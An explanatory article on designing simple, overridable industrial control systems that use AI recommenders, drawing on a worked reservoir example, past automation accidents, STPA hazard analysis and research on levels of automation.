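# Designing simple control systems with AI recommendations that operators can understand and override

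## How AI enters a control decision, and why a person must be able to correct it

An industrial control system keeps a physical process, such as the flow of water to a town or the temperature in a distillation column, close to the state its owners want. Most of this work has been automatic for decades, but an operator on duty supervises the process and is responsible for running it safely. Power companies, chemical plants and others now add artificial intelligence (AI) software to these systems. It forecasts demand, proposes the next control action or, in some plants, sends that action straight to the equipment. An AI component that proposes control actions is a recommender, whether a person or a machine carries them out.

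Recommenders are sometimes wrong, and a wrong command to a pump or a circuit breaker has physical effects that are hard to undo. So the operator needs an override, meaning any action that rejects, changes, suspends or ends the AI's influence on the process. Much of the difficulty with overrides lies in whether the operator has any reason to use one, which depends on how the control decision is made.

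### The control loop

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the basic unit of control as a loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set-point, the target value, and computes a command. An actuator (a valve, a breaker, a motor) carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor measures the result. Many industrial controllers compute the command with PID, a one-line formula that adds three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated so far, and one to how fast the error is changing.

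Control loops can be nested, with a slow supervisory loop supplying the set-points for faster loops beneath it. According to NIST, their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. The operator monitors the process on screens that show its state and history, and can change a set-point there or switch to manual mode, in which a person issues every command.

The protection system is automatic equipment, separate from the control loop, that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers often give it its own sensors and actuators so that a failure of ordinary control cannot disable it. Some newer designs connect the two systems so that the protection equipment can pass information to the control system, but this makes them less separate.

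### A reservoir to think with

In an invented example, a town's reservoir has a surface area of 400 square metres. Its level must not fall below 1.5 m, and it overflows at 5.0 m. Three pumps fill it, each delivering 300 cubic metres an hour. The town draws 200 cubic metres an hour at night, 600 by day and 1,200 during a two-hour morning peak. Every 15 minutes a recommender proposes which pumps to run.

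The level rises or falls, in metres per hour, at (300 × pumps running − demand) ÷ 400:

| Demand (cubic metres an hour) | No pumps | One pump | Two pumps | Three pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, 200 | −0.50 | +0.25 | +1.00 | +1.75 |
| Day, 600 | −1.50 | −0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Morning peak, 1,200 | −3.00 | −2.25 | −1.50 | −0.75 |

Even with every pump running, peak demand lowers the reservoir by 0.75 m an hour, or 1.5 m in total. The level therefore has to be at least 3.0 m when the peak begins, which depends on pump decisions made the night before, when nothing looks urgent. Overfilling can happen faster, since three pumps running at night raise the level from 4.0 m to the overflow in about 34 minutes. A protection system, such as a float switch that cuts power to the pumps near the top, would prevent the overflow but could not keep the reservoir from running empty.

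### Influence without a command

A recommender can fit into this loop in several places. It can replace the controller and switch the pumps directly. It can change the set-point that an ordinary controller then holds, or it can only display a proposal on the operator's screen. It can also affect the outcome without proposing an action, which designers easily overlook.

An AI forecast can cause a shortage even when the operator issues every command. Suppose the software predicts a morning peak of 900 cubic metres an hour, but the actual peak is 1,200. Three pumps deliver exactly 900, so an operator who plans on the forecast has no reason to fill the reservoir beforehand and may let the peak begin with the level at 2.0 m. The reservoir then reaches its minimum level after 40 minutes.

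A ranking or a shortlist works similarly. TenneT, which runs high-voltage grids in the Netherlands and Germany, has a tool called GridOptions in its control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool gives operators evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a conventional recommender gives them one proposal to accept or reject. This is meant to use the operators' own expertise and discourage both blind acceptance and blanket refusal. It seems a real improvement, but the software still determines which options operators see, and they are unlikely to choose one it leaves out.

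An AI's influence on a control decision is hardest to notice when the AI suppresses an alarm. An operator can challenge a bad proposal, but a wrongly suppressed alarm leaves nothing on the screen to challenge. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US energy laboratory, lists handling floods of 1,000 alarms an hour among the uses for eGridGPT, an AI assistant for grid control rooms. Nobody can read an alarm every 3.6 seconds, so some filtering is unavoidable.

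### The kinds of AI in use

Predictive models learn from past records how present conditions relate to a later value, such as tomorrow's demand. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid companies already use them to anticipate swings in supply and demand. At the Swiss grid company Swissgrid, a tool called the Optimizer predicts how much control energy (reserve power that corrects an imbalance between generation and consumption) the grid is about to need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for a person. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the company's own account, the Optimizer began as an advisory tool that sceptical operators hardly used, partly because using it took so much time. The company brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate, and between January and May 2025 the team put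 a fully automatic version into operation. The prediction task stayed much the same as the tool went from advising operators to acting alone, so an assessor can learn little about how much power a model has from knowing what kind of model it is.

Reinforcement-learning controllers learn how to act by trial and error, usually in a simulator, guided by a numerical reward for good results. The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while capturing as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not been able to do this. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how engineers trained the AI on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed the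 AI's proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The AI then took over the valves, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off.

In early 2022 the AI ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, and it has been in routine use for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, reports that it uses 40% less steam than manual control. These figures come from Yokogawa and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Because the comparison is with valves moved by hand, it does not show how the AI would perform against a better conventional controller.

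Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text in response to text. Agents are programs, often built on language models, that carry out a series of steps towards a goal and can use other software to do so. The California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid, uses both to check requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance. When the project was a pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promised in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the AI's suggestions would remain advisory.

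Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a system that is now live. One component answers staff questions about operating procedures, with citations. An agent also checks more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. The reviewers still make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at the vendor, and his article reports speeds but not how many faulty requests the agent failed to flag. That number matters more than speed because a flag is a kind of ranking, which busy reviewers use to decide where to look.

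Predictive models appear mostly close to the process and language models mostly in the business systems above it, as the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, note in their 2025 joint guidance.

### Bainbridge's ironies

ENEOS operators handled the valves because conventional automation could not. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described their position some forty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In her account, a designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to remove them from the system by automating whatever can be automated. The operators must then supervise the automation and do the remaining tasks, an arbitrary collection that nobody chose with a human in mind.

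Supervision includes taking over when something goes wrong, which requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. A skilled operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost that timing and become a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Operators also need a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that operators in manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The process is probably also behaving abnormally by then, so taking over requires more skill than average from an operator who is out of practice.

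Another irony is that the owner installed the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to confirm that its decisions are correct. Nobody can verify such decisions one by one as they happen. Bainbridge argues that the operator can at best judge whether they look acceptable. The computers she described followed rules that someone had written down, but a model that learned its behaviour from data has no such rules to consult, which makes the operator's position worse.

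The ENEOS column shows how the argument applies today. Yokogawa says that ending manual valve adjustments reduced operators' workload and stress, which is no doubt a benefit. Operators also lost practice at a task they had been doing nearly a hundred times a day. They can still stop the AI, but to return to conventional operation they would presumably have to adjust those valves by hand. An ENEOS manager who welcomes the system mentions that experienced staff are retiring. Neither company explains in its account how the remaining operators stay in practice.

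Bainbridge's short paper argues from scattered studies and has no experiment of its own. It also makes exceptions. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the plant shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if no automatic response is reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. The case for a person who can correct the machine is strongest for processes that must keep running and that leave some minutes to think, such as a town's water supply. The argument has lasted. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) examines case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persist.

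### Simplicity and overridability

The system should therefore be simple and overridable. A system is simple if the operator can follow what it is doing and tell when it has gone wrong. This applies to the recommender, controllers and screens together, so a system with a small model and a cluttered display is not simple. A system is overridable if the operator's corrections reach the equipment and take effect in time, whatever the AI is doing.

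An operator needs both an override and enough information to know when to use it. Suppose the reservoir stands at 2.6 m an hour before the morning peak, and the recommender proposes running one pump. The level is rising and no alarm is sounding. But one pump will raise the level only to 2.85 m by the start of the peak, and it will then fall below the minimum 12 minutes before the peak ends, even if all three pumps run throughout the peak. The operator can prevent this by starting the other two pumps at least six minutes before the peak, but after that no pump command will help. An operator who sees only a rising level and a reasonable-looking proposal will not use the override, however good it is. Displaying the expected level at the end of the peak would show the operator the need to intervene, but without an override the operator could not act on it.

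Bainbridge likewise argued that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them using methods, and at a pace, that people can follow, even where another method would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the reasoning to find where the disagreement starts. For the same reason, she held that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

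Decisions that nobody can understand also cause problems beyond the control room where they are made. RAND describes thousands of simulations in which a power grid's performance began to decline as more of the companies running it acquired AI. The companies without AI struggled to understand their neighbours' unexpected actions.

Simplicity may reduce efficiency somewhat, as Bainbridge conceded, though perhaps less than engineers fear. TenneT's tool includes complexity among its criteria for evaluating strategies, and *GridOptions Tool* reports that the resulting strategies still improve on the ones operators already knew.

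A simple design also makes the override easier to get right, because the AI has fewer ways to affect the process. Suppose the reservoir's recommender also supplies the demand forecast, which the low-level warning uses to determine whether a falling level matters. An operator who distrusts the recommender switches it off and chooses the pumps by hand, but the warning still uses the bad forecast and so fails to sound.

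## How complexity hides failures

The reservoir's low-level warning did not sound, although every part of the system worked as designed. Complexity can hide failures in at least five ways, all older than machine learning. Three accidents, none involving a component that had learned from data, illustrate them: an airliner's plunge over the Pacific in 1985, an explosion at a Welsh oil refinery in 1994 and the North American blackout of 2003.

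### Parts that work alone and fail together

Two parts that each pass every test individually can still fail when combined. Suppose the reservoir's recommender stops the pumps whenever it can save electricity, and a timer keeps each motor off for 30 minutes after a stop to prevent overheating. Ten minutes before the morning peak, with the level at 3.2 m, the recommender stops all three pumps, with a restart planned for when the peak begins. The timer blocks the restart until 20 minutes into the peak, and the reservoir falls to its minimum level about 69 minutes into the peak. Without the timer, the level would have stayed above the minimum throughout the peak.

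Small differences in timing can have the same effect. Sha's *CPS Runtime Architecture And Automated Transformation of Applications* describes two computers that run the same program so that one can replace the other. Because their clocks differ slightly, one receives a command in its ninth cycle and the other in its tenth. They then act differently, though neither is faulty.

Tests often miss such faults because they may appear only after a rare coincidence. Engineers can instead use model checking, in which software works through every state a design can reach. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, tried this on a laboratory flight-control system with two computers. The check took 35 hours when the control programs had to handle the timing differences, and less than 30 seconds when a separate layer of software kept the computers in step. Sha helped develop that layer. The experiment covered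 only one system and measured checking time, not accidents. Still, the more than 4,000-fold difference suggests that interactions can account for most of the difficulty in checking a design.

A timing fault also contributed to the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, used control-room software compiled from four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). The software contained a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two processes reaches shared data first. The error stopped the alarm program, and engineers took about eight weeks to find it.

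### Automation that compensates until it runs out of range

A controller responds to a fault as it does to any other disturbance, by increasing its correction to keep the process on target. The reading that operators watch therefore stays normal, and only the larger correction shows that something is wrong. When the controller reaches its limit, the reading can change quickly.

Suppose a controller holds a reservoir at 4.0 m and a pipe starts leaking 250 cubic metres an hour. At night the pumps must now deliver 450 cubic metres an hour instead of 200. By day they deliver 850 of the 900 available, which still keeps the level at 4.0 m. During the morning peak, however, the level falls by 2.75 m instead of 1.5 m and crosses the minimum 11 minutes before the peak ends. An operator watching only the level has no warning until the peak, but one watching pump output could have noticed the leak the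 night before.

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet on autopilot when its outer right engine lost power. The remaining engines pushed the aircraft to the right. The autopilot resisted by turning the control wheel left, which moved surfaces on the wings. It could not use the rudder, the surface that pilots learn to use when an engine fails. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what followed from the flight recorder:

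| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | Near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | Captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds covered by this table, the autopilot's correction tripled while the bank angle changed by about one degree. After the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

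The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Apart from the falling airspeed, only the turned control wheel showed the problem, and pilots did not regularly check it. But the masking explains only part of the accident, because the captain's instruments showed a growing bank from about 10:14. He missed it because he was concentrating on airspeed. The NTSB gave his preoccupation and poor monitoring as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

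### One reading behind several functions

Several functions that rely on one sensor can all be wrong at once, and their agreement makes the error more convincing. Suppose the reservoir's level sensor freezes at 4.5 m during the day. The recommender recommends running no pumps, the screen shows a comfortable level and the low-level alarm stays silent. All three depend on the same frozen reading, though an operator might take them as separate pieces of evidence. The reservoir reaches its minimum two hours later, and the float switch cannot prevent this because it guards only against overflow.

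A second sensor for the alarm would help, and so would checking whether the measured water level changes as expected. With no pumps running and the town drawing 600 cubic metres an hour, the level has to fall by 1.5 m an hour, so a constant reading indicates a fault.

Relying on one reading can be dangerous even in a heavily tested design. In the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could cause software to push the nose down repeatedly. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Such a check helps little if the AI has already used the same reading.

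### Silence that looks like normal operation

An alarm system is silent both when the process is healthy and when the alarm system itself has failed. FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped at 14:14 on 14 August 2003, and the operators did not know. The server running it failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Staff restarted the system at 15:08 and it appeared to work, but the alarms were still not working and nobody tested them.

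The company had begun losing major power lines at 15:05. Because the alarm had failed, operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. They found out at 15:41, when the control-room lights flickered, as ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* recounts. By then 87 minutes had passed since the last alarm, and it was too late to stabilise the grid.

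The blackout began shortly after 16:00 and affected an estimated 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the US cost at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

The software was only partly to blame. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the organisation responsible for grid reliability standards in North America, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. The Task Force also criticised FirstEnergy's communications, training and tree-trimming. People also decide whether a control room can detect that its alarms have failed. The alarm failure did not bring down the lines, but it deprived the operators of time in which they might have contained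 the damage.

A designer can make the failure visible with a heartbeat, a signal that the alarm system sends every minute to a separate device. The device sounds if the signal stops. The signal should pass through the same steps as a real alarm, from measurement to screen, because otherwise it may continue while the alarms are stuck.

### More alarms than anyone can read

Too many alarms can hide a failure as effectively as having none. ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management, treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator as a flood. Floods usually happen because designers judge each alarm separately, although one event can trigger many of them. If a power dip stops the reservoir's three pumps, each may trigger alarms for a stopped motor, low voltage and low pressure. Alarms for low inflow, a falling level and a missed forecast bring the total to twelve. None of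 them shows how many minutes remain before the reservoir reaches its minimum, which is what the operator needs to know.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. A valve at the outlet of a vessel stuck shut while liquid continued to flow in, and at 13:23, about five hours after the upset, some 20 tonnes of escaped hydrocarbons exploded. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. Even with the alarms split equally, each operator would have had about twelve times the rate that the standard now defines as a flood.

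*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, records that the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The regulator also found that the screens gave no proper overview of the process and that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. A display comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it would probably have revealed the problem, despite the false valve reading. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

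### What learned components add

A learned recommender can fail in all these ways, and its errors are also harder to diagnose because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. An engineer who finds a strange pump proposal in the records cannot easily tell which other conditions would produce it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that this makes errors harder to correct and can lengthen recovery.

Changing a learned component is also risky. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), an early account of this problem from Google, summarizes it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training adjusts the influence of all the inputs together. Suppose the reservoir's forecast uses temperature and a calendar of summer holidays. Both are associated with high demand, so training divides the effect between them. If engineers remove the calendar and retrain the model, temperature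 gains influence, and the forecast changes even for a hot day outside the holidays. In conventional software, an engineer can usually find the lines that use an input and change only those.

The model may also lose accuracy without being changed, because the process or its data no longer match what it was trained on. This is called model drift. Suppose a new dairy raises the reservoir's morning peak from 1,200 to 1,400 cubic metres an hour. The level now has to be 4.0 m when the peak begins, but the recommender still proposes 3.2 m, which used to leave a margin. The reservoir reaches its minimum after 82 minutes. The proposals appear as promptly as before, with no sign that the model is out of date. Drift may stay hidden even longer if an ordinary controller beneath the recommender compensates for its poor set-points.

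The agencies' 2025 guidance treats drift as a current risk to industrial systems and warns that AI usually makes the whole system more complex. It adds that false alarms from AI can distract operators, and that the risk of cascading failure rises when actions depend more tightly on one another. These are expert warnings, not measured failure rates. The RAND simulations of power grids are consistent with them but are not operating experience.

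### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however well people run them. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see, and tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack in which to stop it. Perrow counted chemical plants and aircraft among the systems with both properties. Small failures in these systems will eventually combine in an unforeseen way and spread before anyone understands them.

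Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device brings new interactions. He also thought no organisation could fully suit such a system, because unexpected interactions require operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to manage both. On aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, they found few serious accidents despite dangerous, fast-moving work. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a readiness to let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. This answers Perrow's point about organisation fairly well, since a crew can follow strict rules in routine work and defer to expertise in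 an emergency. It answers his main claim less well, because a good record does not rule out a rare disaster. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found a series of close calls behind the apparently excellent record of US nuclear forces.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that both sides confuse safety with reliability. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component meets its specification. The designer should state the constraints that keep the system safe, then check whether anything can violate them. Flight 006 fits her account because the autopilot worked as designed, and a more reliable one would not have helped. The design lacked a constraint requiring that pilots know when the autopilot is near its limit.

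Leveson's approach is the most useful of these to designers, because they can test a design against a written constraint. Perrow's claim is hard to test, since his supporters can count any accident as confirmation and any quiet decade as luck. Yet he was right to make designers suspicious of each added part, and his idea of coupling suggests a practical remedy, which is to add slack so that people have time to deal with an interaction nobody predicted. If the reservoir started the morning peak at 3.5 m instead of 3.0 m, the operator would have another 40 minutes, whatever the cause of the trouble.

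### How much complexity a controller needs

A designer can also simplify too much. Ross Ashby showed in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a controller needs enough different responses to handle the disturbances it faces. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R available responses, and that under any one response each disturbance produces a different outcome. The controller then cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D ÷ R. If the reservoir's controller always runs two pumps, it has one response to three levels of demand, so there are three outcomes: the water level rises at night, stays steady by day and falls during the peak.

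The controller also needs enough information to choose the right response, even if that makes it less simple. A simple rule might start all the pumps when the level falls below 2.5 m and stop them at 3.0 m. That works at night, but peak demand may begin when the level is 2.6 m, and then even three pumps cannot prevent a shortage. The rule needs to include the time of day so that it can fill the reservoir before the peak.

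Ashby's law sets a minimum for the variety of responses a controller needs, so it justifies the clock but not every input, mode and alarm a system has accumulated. A mode that doesn't help handle any real disturbance gives the operator one more thing to misunderstand.

A designer can also simplify a screen without simplifying the system. Suppose the designer replaces twelve status readings with one green light marked "AI healthy". The same twelve things can still fail, but the operator is less likely to find out which one did. The autopilot on Flight 006 similarly made the cockpit calmer without removing the underlying problem. Operators still need summaries, as the missing overview at Milford Haven shows. A good summary gives them access to the details behind it and clearly shows when its data are missing or old.

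Moving complexity is sometimes worthwhile. The software layer that Sha describes moved the timing problem out of the control programs and into one place, in about 2,000 lines of code. Engineers could verify that code formally, by mathematical proof or exhaustive checking, and then reuse it. Hiding the timing problem behind a tidier screen would have left every control program as hard to check as before.

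### An inventory of removable complexity

To find what can go, a designer should sit down with an operator and list every input, mode, dependency and alarm. A mode is any setting that changes how the system responds to the same conditions. A dependency is anything that one part needs from another, including a shared server, clock or power supply. The two of them then ask of each item what would fail if it went. For the reservoir, part of the inventory might look like this:

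| Item | What fails if it goes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Recommender, display and low-level alarm together | Keep, and give the alarm its own sensor |
| Time of day | Filling before the morning peak | Keep |
| Holiday calendar | Almost nothing: forecasts for past days are about as accurate without it | Remove |
| Economy mode | A small saving in electricity | Remove |
| Forecast used by the low-level warning | Nothing, if the warning uses a fixed minimum for each hour | Remove |
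| Low-pressure alarm on a stopped pump | Nothing: the operator already knows that the pump has stopped | Remove |
| Alarm for a pump that fails to start | Warning that inflow is too low | Keep |

If nothing important fails, the item is a candidate for removal. If several functions fail together, the designer should separate them or provide a second source. If something important fails without any visible sign, the system needs a way to reveal the loss.

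Removing a few items can eliminate many possible interactions, because each item could interact with all the others. The seven items in the table form 21 pairs. After the removals and the addition of a second level sensor, four items remain, which form six pairs. Not every pair matters, but someone has to work out which ones do.

The operator's part in the inventory is important because an alarm that looks redundant on paper may be the one the night shift relies on. People can list only the dependencies they know about, and nobody at FirstEnergy would have listed the race condition. The designer should therefore repeat the exercise in a simulator, disconnecting or freezing one item at a time and checking the results against the inventory. If freezing the holiday calendar changes when the low-level warning sounds, the designer has found a dependency missing from the inventory.

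## Deciding whether to use AI and how much authority to give it

The AI recommender may be the largest item that can be removed from such an inventory. It requires a model, training data, a link to the control network and someone to maintain them all, and leaving it out is easiest before installation. A designer can decide whether to use AI and how much authority to give it in five steps: stating the need, trying the simplest established method, measuring what AI adds, listing the commands that could cause harm, and granting the lowest authority level that still yields the benefit. The authority level determines what the AI can do without a person. From lowest to highest, the AI may only read data, advise the operator, change set-points within limits, or act directly on the equipment.

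### Stating the need

A useful statement of need describes what the process must do without specifying the technology. For the reservoir, it might be "keep the level between 1.5 and 5.0 m, and spend less on electricity for pumping". Writing "use AI to optimise pumping" instead would settle the choice of technology in advance.

It is easy to settle on AI without comparing it with a simpler method. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, tells owners to consider an established method before a more complex AI one. Its worked example, on maintaining an industrial generator, sets concrete targets, such as 30 days' warning of a failure and 25% less downtime. But the example's stated goal is already an "AI-powered" solution, and it never compares AI with anything simpler,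 such as a fixed limit on vibration. An AI system could meet every target and still do no better than the fixed limit.

### Trying a simple method and measuring what AI adds

Suppose the town has an eight-hour night, a two-hour morning peak and a 14-hour day, and electricity costs half as much at night. A timetable that needs only a clock and a level sensor fills the reservoir to 3.5 m before the peak, then runs three pumps during the peak and two during the day. The level falls to 2.0 m by the end of the peak and stays there until night.

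The town uses 12,400 cubic metres of water a day under any controller, so a better one can save money only by pumping more of it at night, when electricity is cheaper. Filling the reservoir to the brim every night and draining it to the minimum by evening would move another 800 cubic metres to the cheaper hours and cut the bill by about 3.5%, but it would leave no margin at either end. Keeping a half-metre margin at both ends reduces the saving to 1.8%, and a revised timetable could achieve most of that without AI. The AI would add only what it saves on days when demand differs from what the timetable assumes.

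Engineers can measure this by running the recommender read-only beside the timetable for several months, then calculating what each would have cost on the same days. The record should include unusual days, such as a heatwave or a burst main. Engineers should tune the timetable first, because a weak baseline, like the manual control in Yokogawa's comparison, makes the AI look better than it is. The gain also has to cover the upkeep. CISA and its partners ask owners to consider whether they have the staff to maintain an AI system and what the extra hardware and exposure to attackers will cost. If the AI would save only 1% on one small reservoir, it is probably sensible to keep the timetable.

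### Listing the commands that could cause harm

If the gain is worth having, the designer needs to know what the AI could do wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for this, based on Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control. Thomas (2020) describes its four steps in *STPA Introduction*. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each one could occur.

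For the reservoir, the losses are flood damage and a town without water. The hazards are water levels above 5.0 m and below 1.5 m. The control structure shows who commands what and who receives which readings. Here the recommender switches the pumps, the level sensor sends readings to the recommender and the operator, and the operator can override. At this stage it helps to assume that the recommender has direct control, even if nobody intends to grant it, because the analysis then shows what is at stake.

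An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. Omitting a command counts too. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, distinguish four types:

| Type | Example on the reservoir | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Command not given | The recommender runs no pumps in the last hour before the peak, with the level at 3.2 m | The peak begins at 2.7 m, and even three pumps cannot prevent a shortage 96 minutes later |
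| Command given when it causes harm | The recommender starts three pumps at night, with the level at 4.5 m | The reservoir overflows after 17 minutes |
| Command given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The peak begins at 3.0 m, and the recommender starts three pumps 15 minutes into it | The level reaches its minimum 45 minutes before the peak ends |
| Command stopped too soon or applied too long | The recommender fills the reservoir from 3.0 m at night, running three pumps for 75 minutes | The reservoir overflows after 69 minutes |

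The context is essential because running three pumps is correct before the peak but would be wrong in the middle of the night with the level at 4.5 m. Leveson and Thomas therefore have analysts record the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. Each entry is then reversed to give a design constraint. For the reservoir, a constraint might be that the recommender must never run three pumps at night when the level is above 4.0 m. At 4.0 m, overflow is still at least 34 minutes away, so two of the recommender's 15-minute cycles pass before any harm is done.

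The float switch would probably prevent both overflows, but the two entries stay on the list because a safeguard may fail or prove inadequate, and nobody would deliberately design a recommender to rely on it. The second type also includes commands for the right action in the wrong amount, such as the proposal to run one pump with the level at 2.6 m, an hour before the peak.

In the fourth step, analysts ask why each unsafe command might occur. The recommender might run no pumps before the peak because its forecast is too low, the level sensor has frozen or the new dairy has made its model out of date. A correct command might also be lost on the network. If the AI only advises, the analysts need to go through the table again with the operator as the source of the commands. An operator may, for example, leave the pumps off because no proposal appeared. Lowering the AI's authority gives a person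 a chance to stop an unsafe command, but does not remove the command from the list.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, and that in every comparison STPA has found everything older methods found and more. They helped develop the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. Even if the types are complete, a team may still miss some contexts. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because beginners get stuck there and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

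### Scales of automation

The designer can now decide how much of this to put in the AI's hands. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and produced a ten-level scale that researchers still use. Here it is in simplified form, beside the authority levels used for the reservoir:

| Level | What the computer does | Authority level |
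|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the operator decides and acts | None |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or only one | Advise |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal if the operator approves | Advise |
| 6 | Carries out its proposal unless the operator vetoes it in time | Act directly |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | Act directly |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked, or only if it decides to | Act directly |
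| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | Act directly |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is busy with a burst main, the pumps stay off at level 5 but start at level 6. Levels 8 to 10 are hard to reconcile with any override, because operators cannot reject an action they don't know about.

The scale describes who decides, but not how much damage a bad decision can do. An AI that changes a level set-point by 10 cm and one that can start any pump could both be at level 7. The scale therefore has no separate level for permission to change set-points within limits, although those limits may matter more to safety than the level does.

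One number also cannot describe a system that automates some jobs heavily and others lightly. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level of automation. At the reservoir, forecasting (analysis) might be automatic while the operator chooses and starts the pumps. An AI that suppresses alarms is highly automated at acquiring information even if it never issues a command. They also argue that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it, so a designer who chooses a level also decides what the operator's job will be.

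### How more automation affects the operator

The main evidence on that choice is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, that Onnasch and colleagues published in 2014. It covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it automated a later stage of the work, or did more within one stage. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects in a usable form, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated how well the rankings agreed. The resulting correlation runs from −1 to +1:

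| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine work and seemed to reduce workload, but people had less situation awareness (knowledge of what the process is doing and where it is heading) and did worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

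The trade-off between routine performance and performance after a breakdown seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that covered this change, more automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so there is very little evidence for the second correlation.

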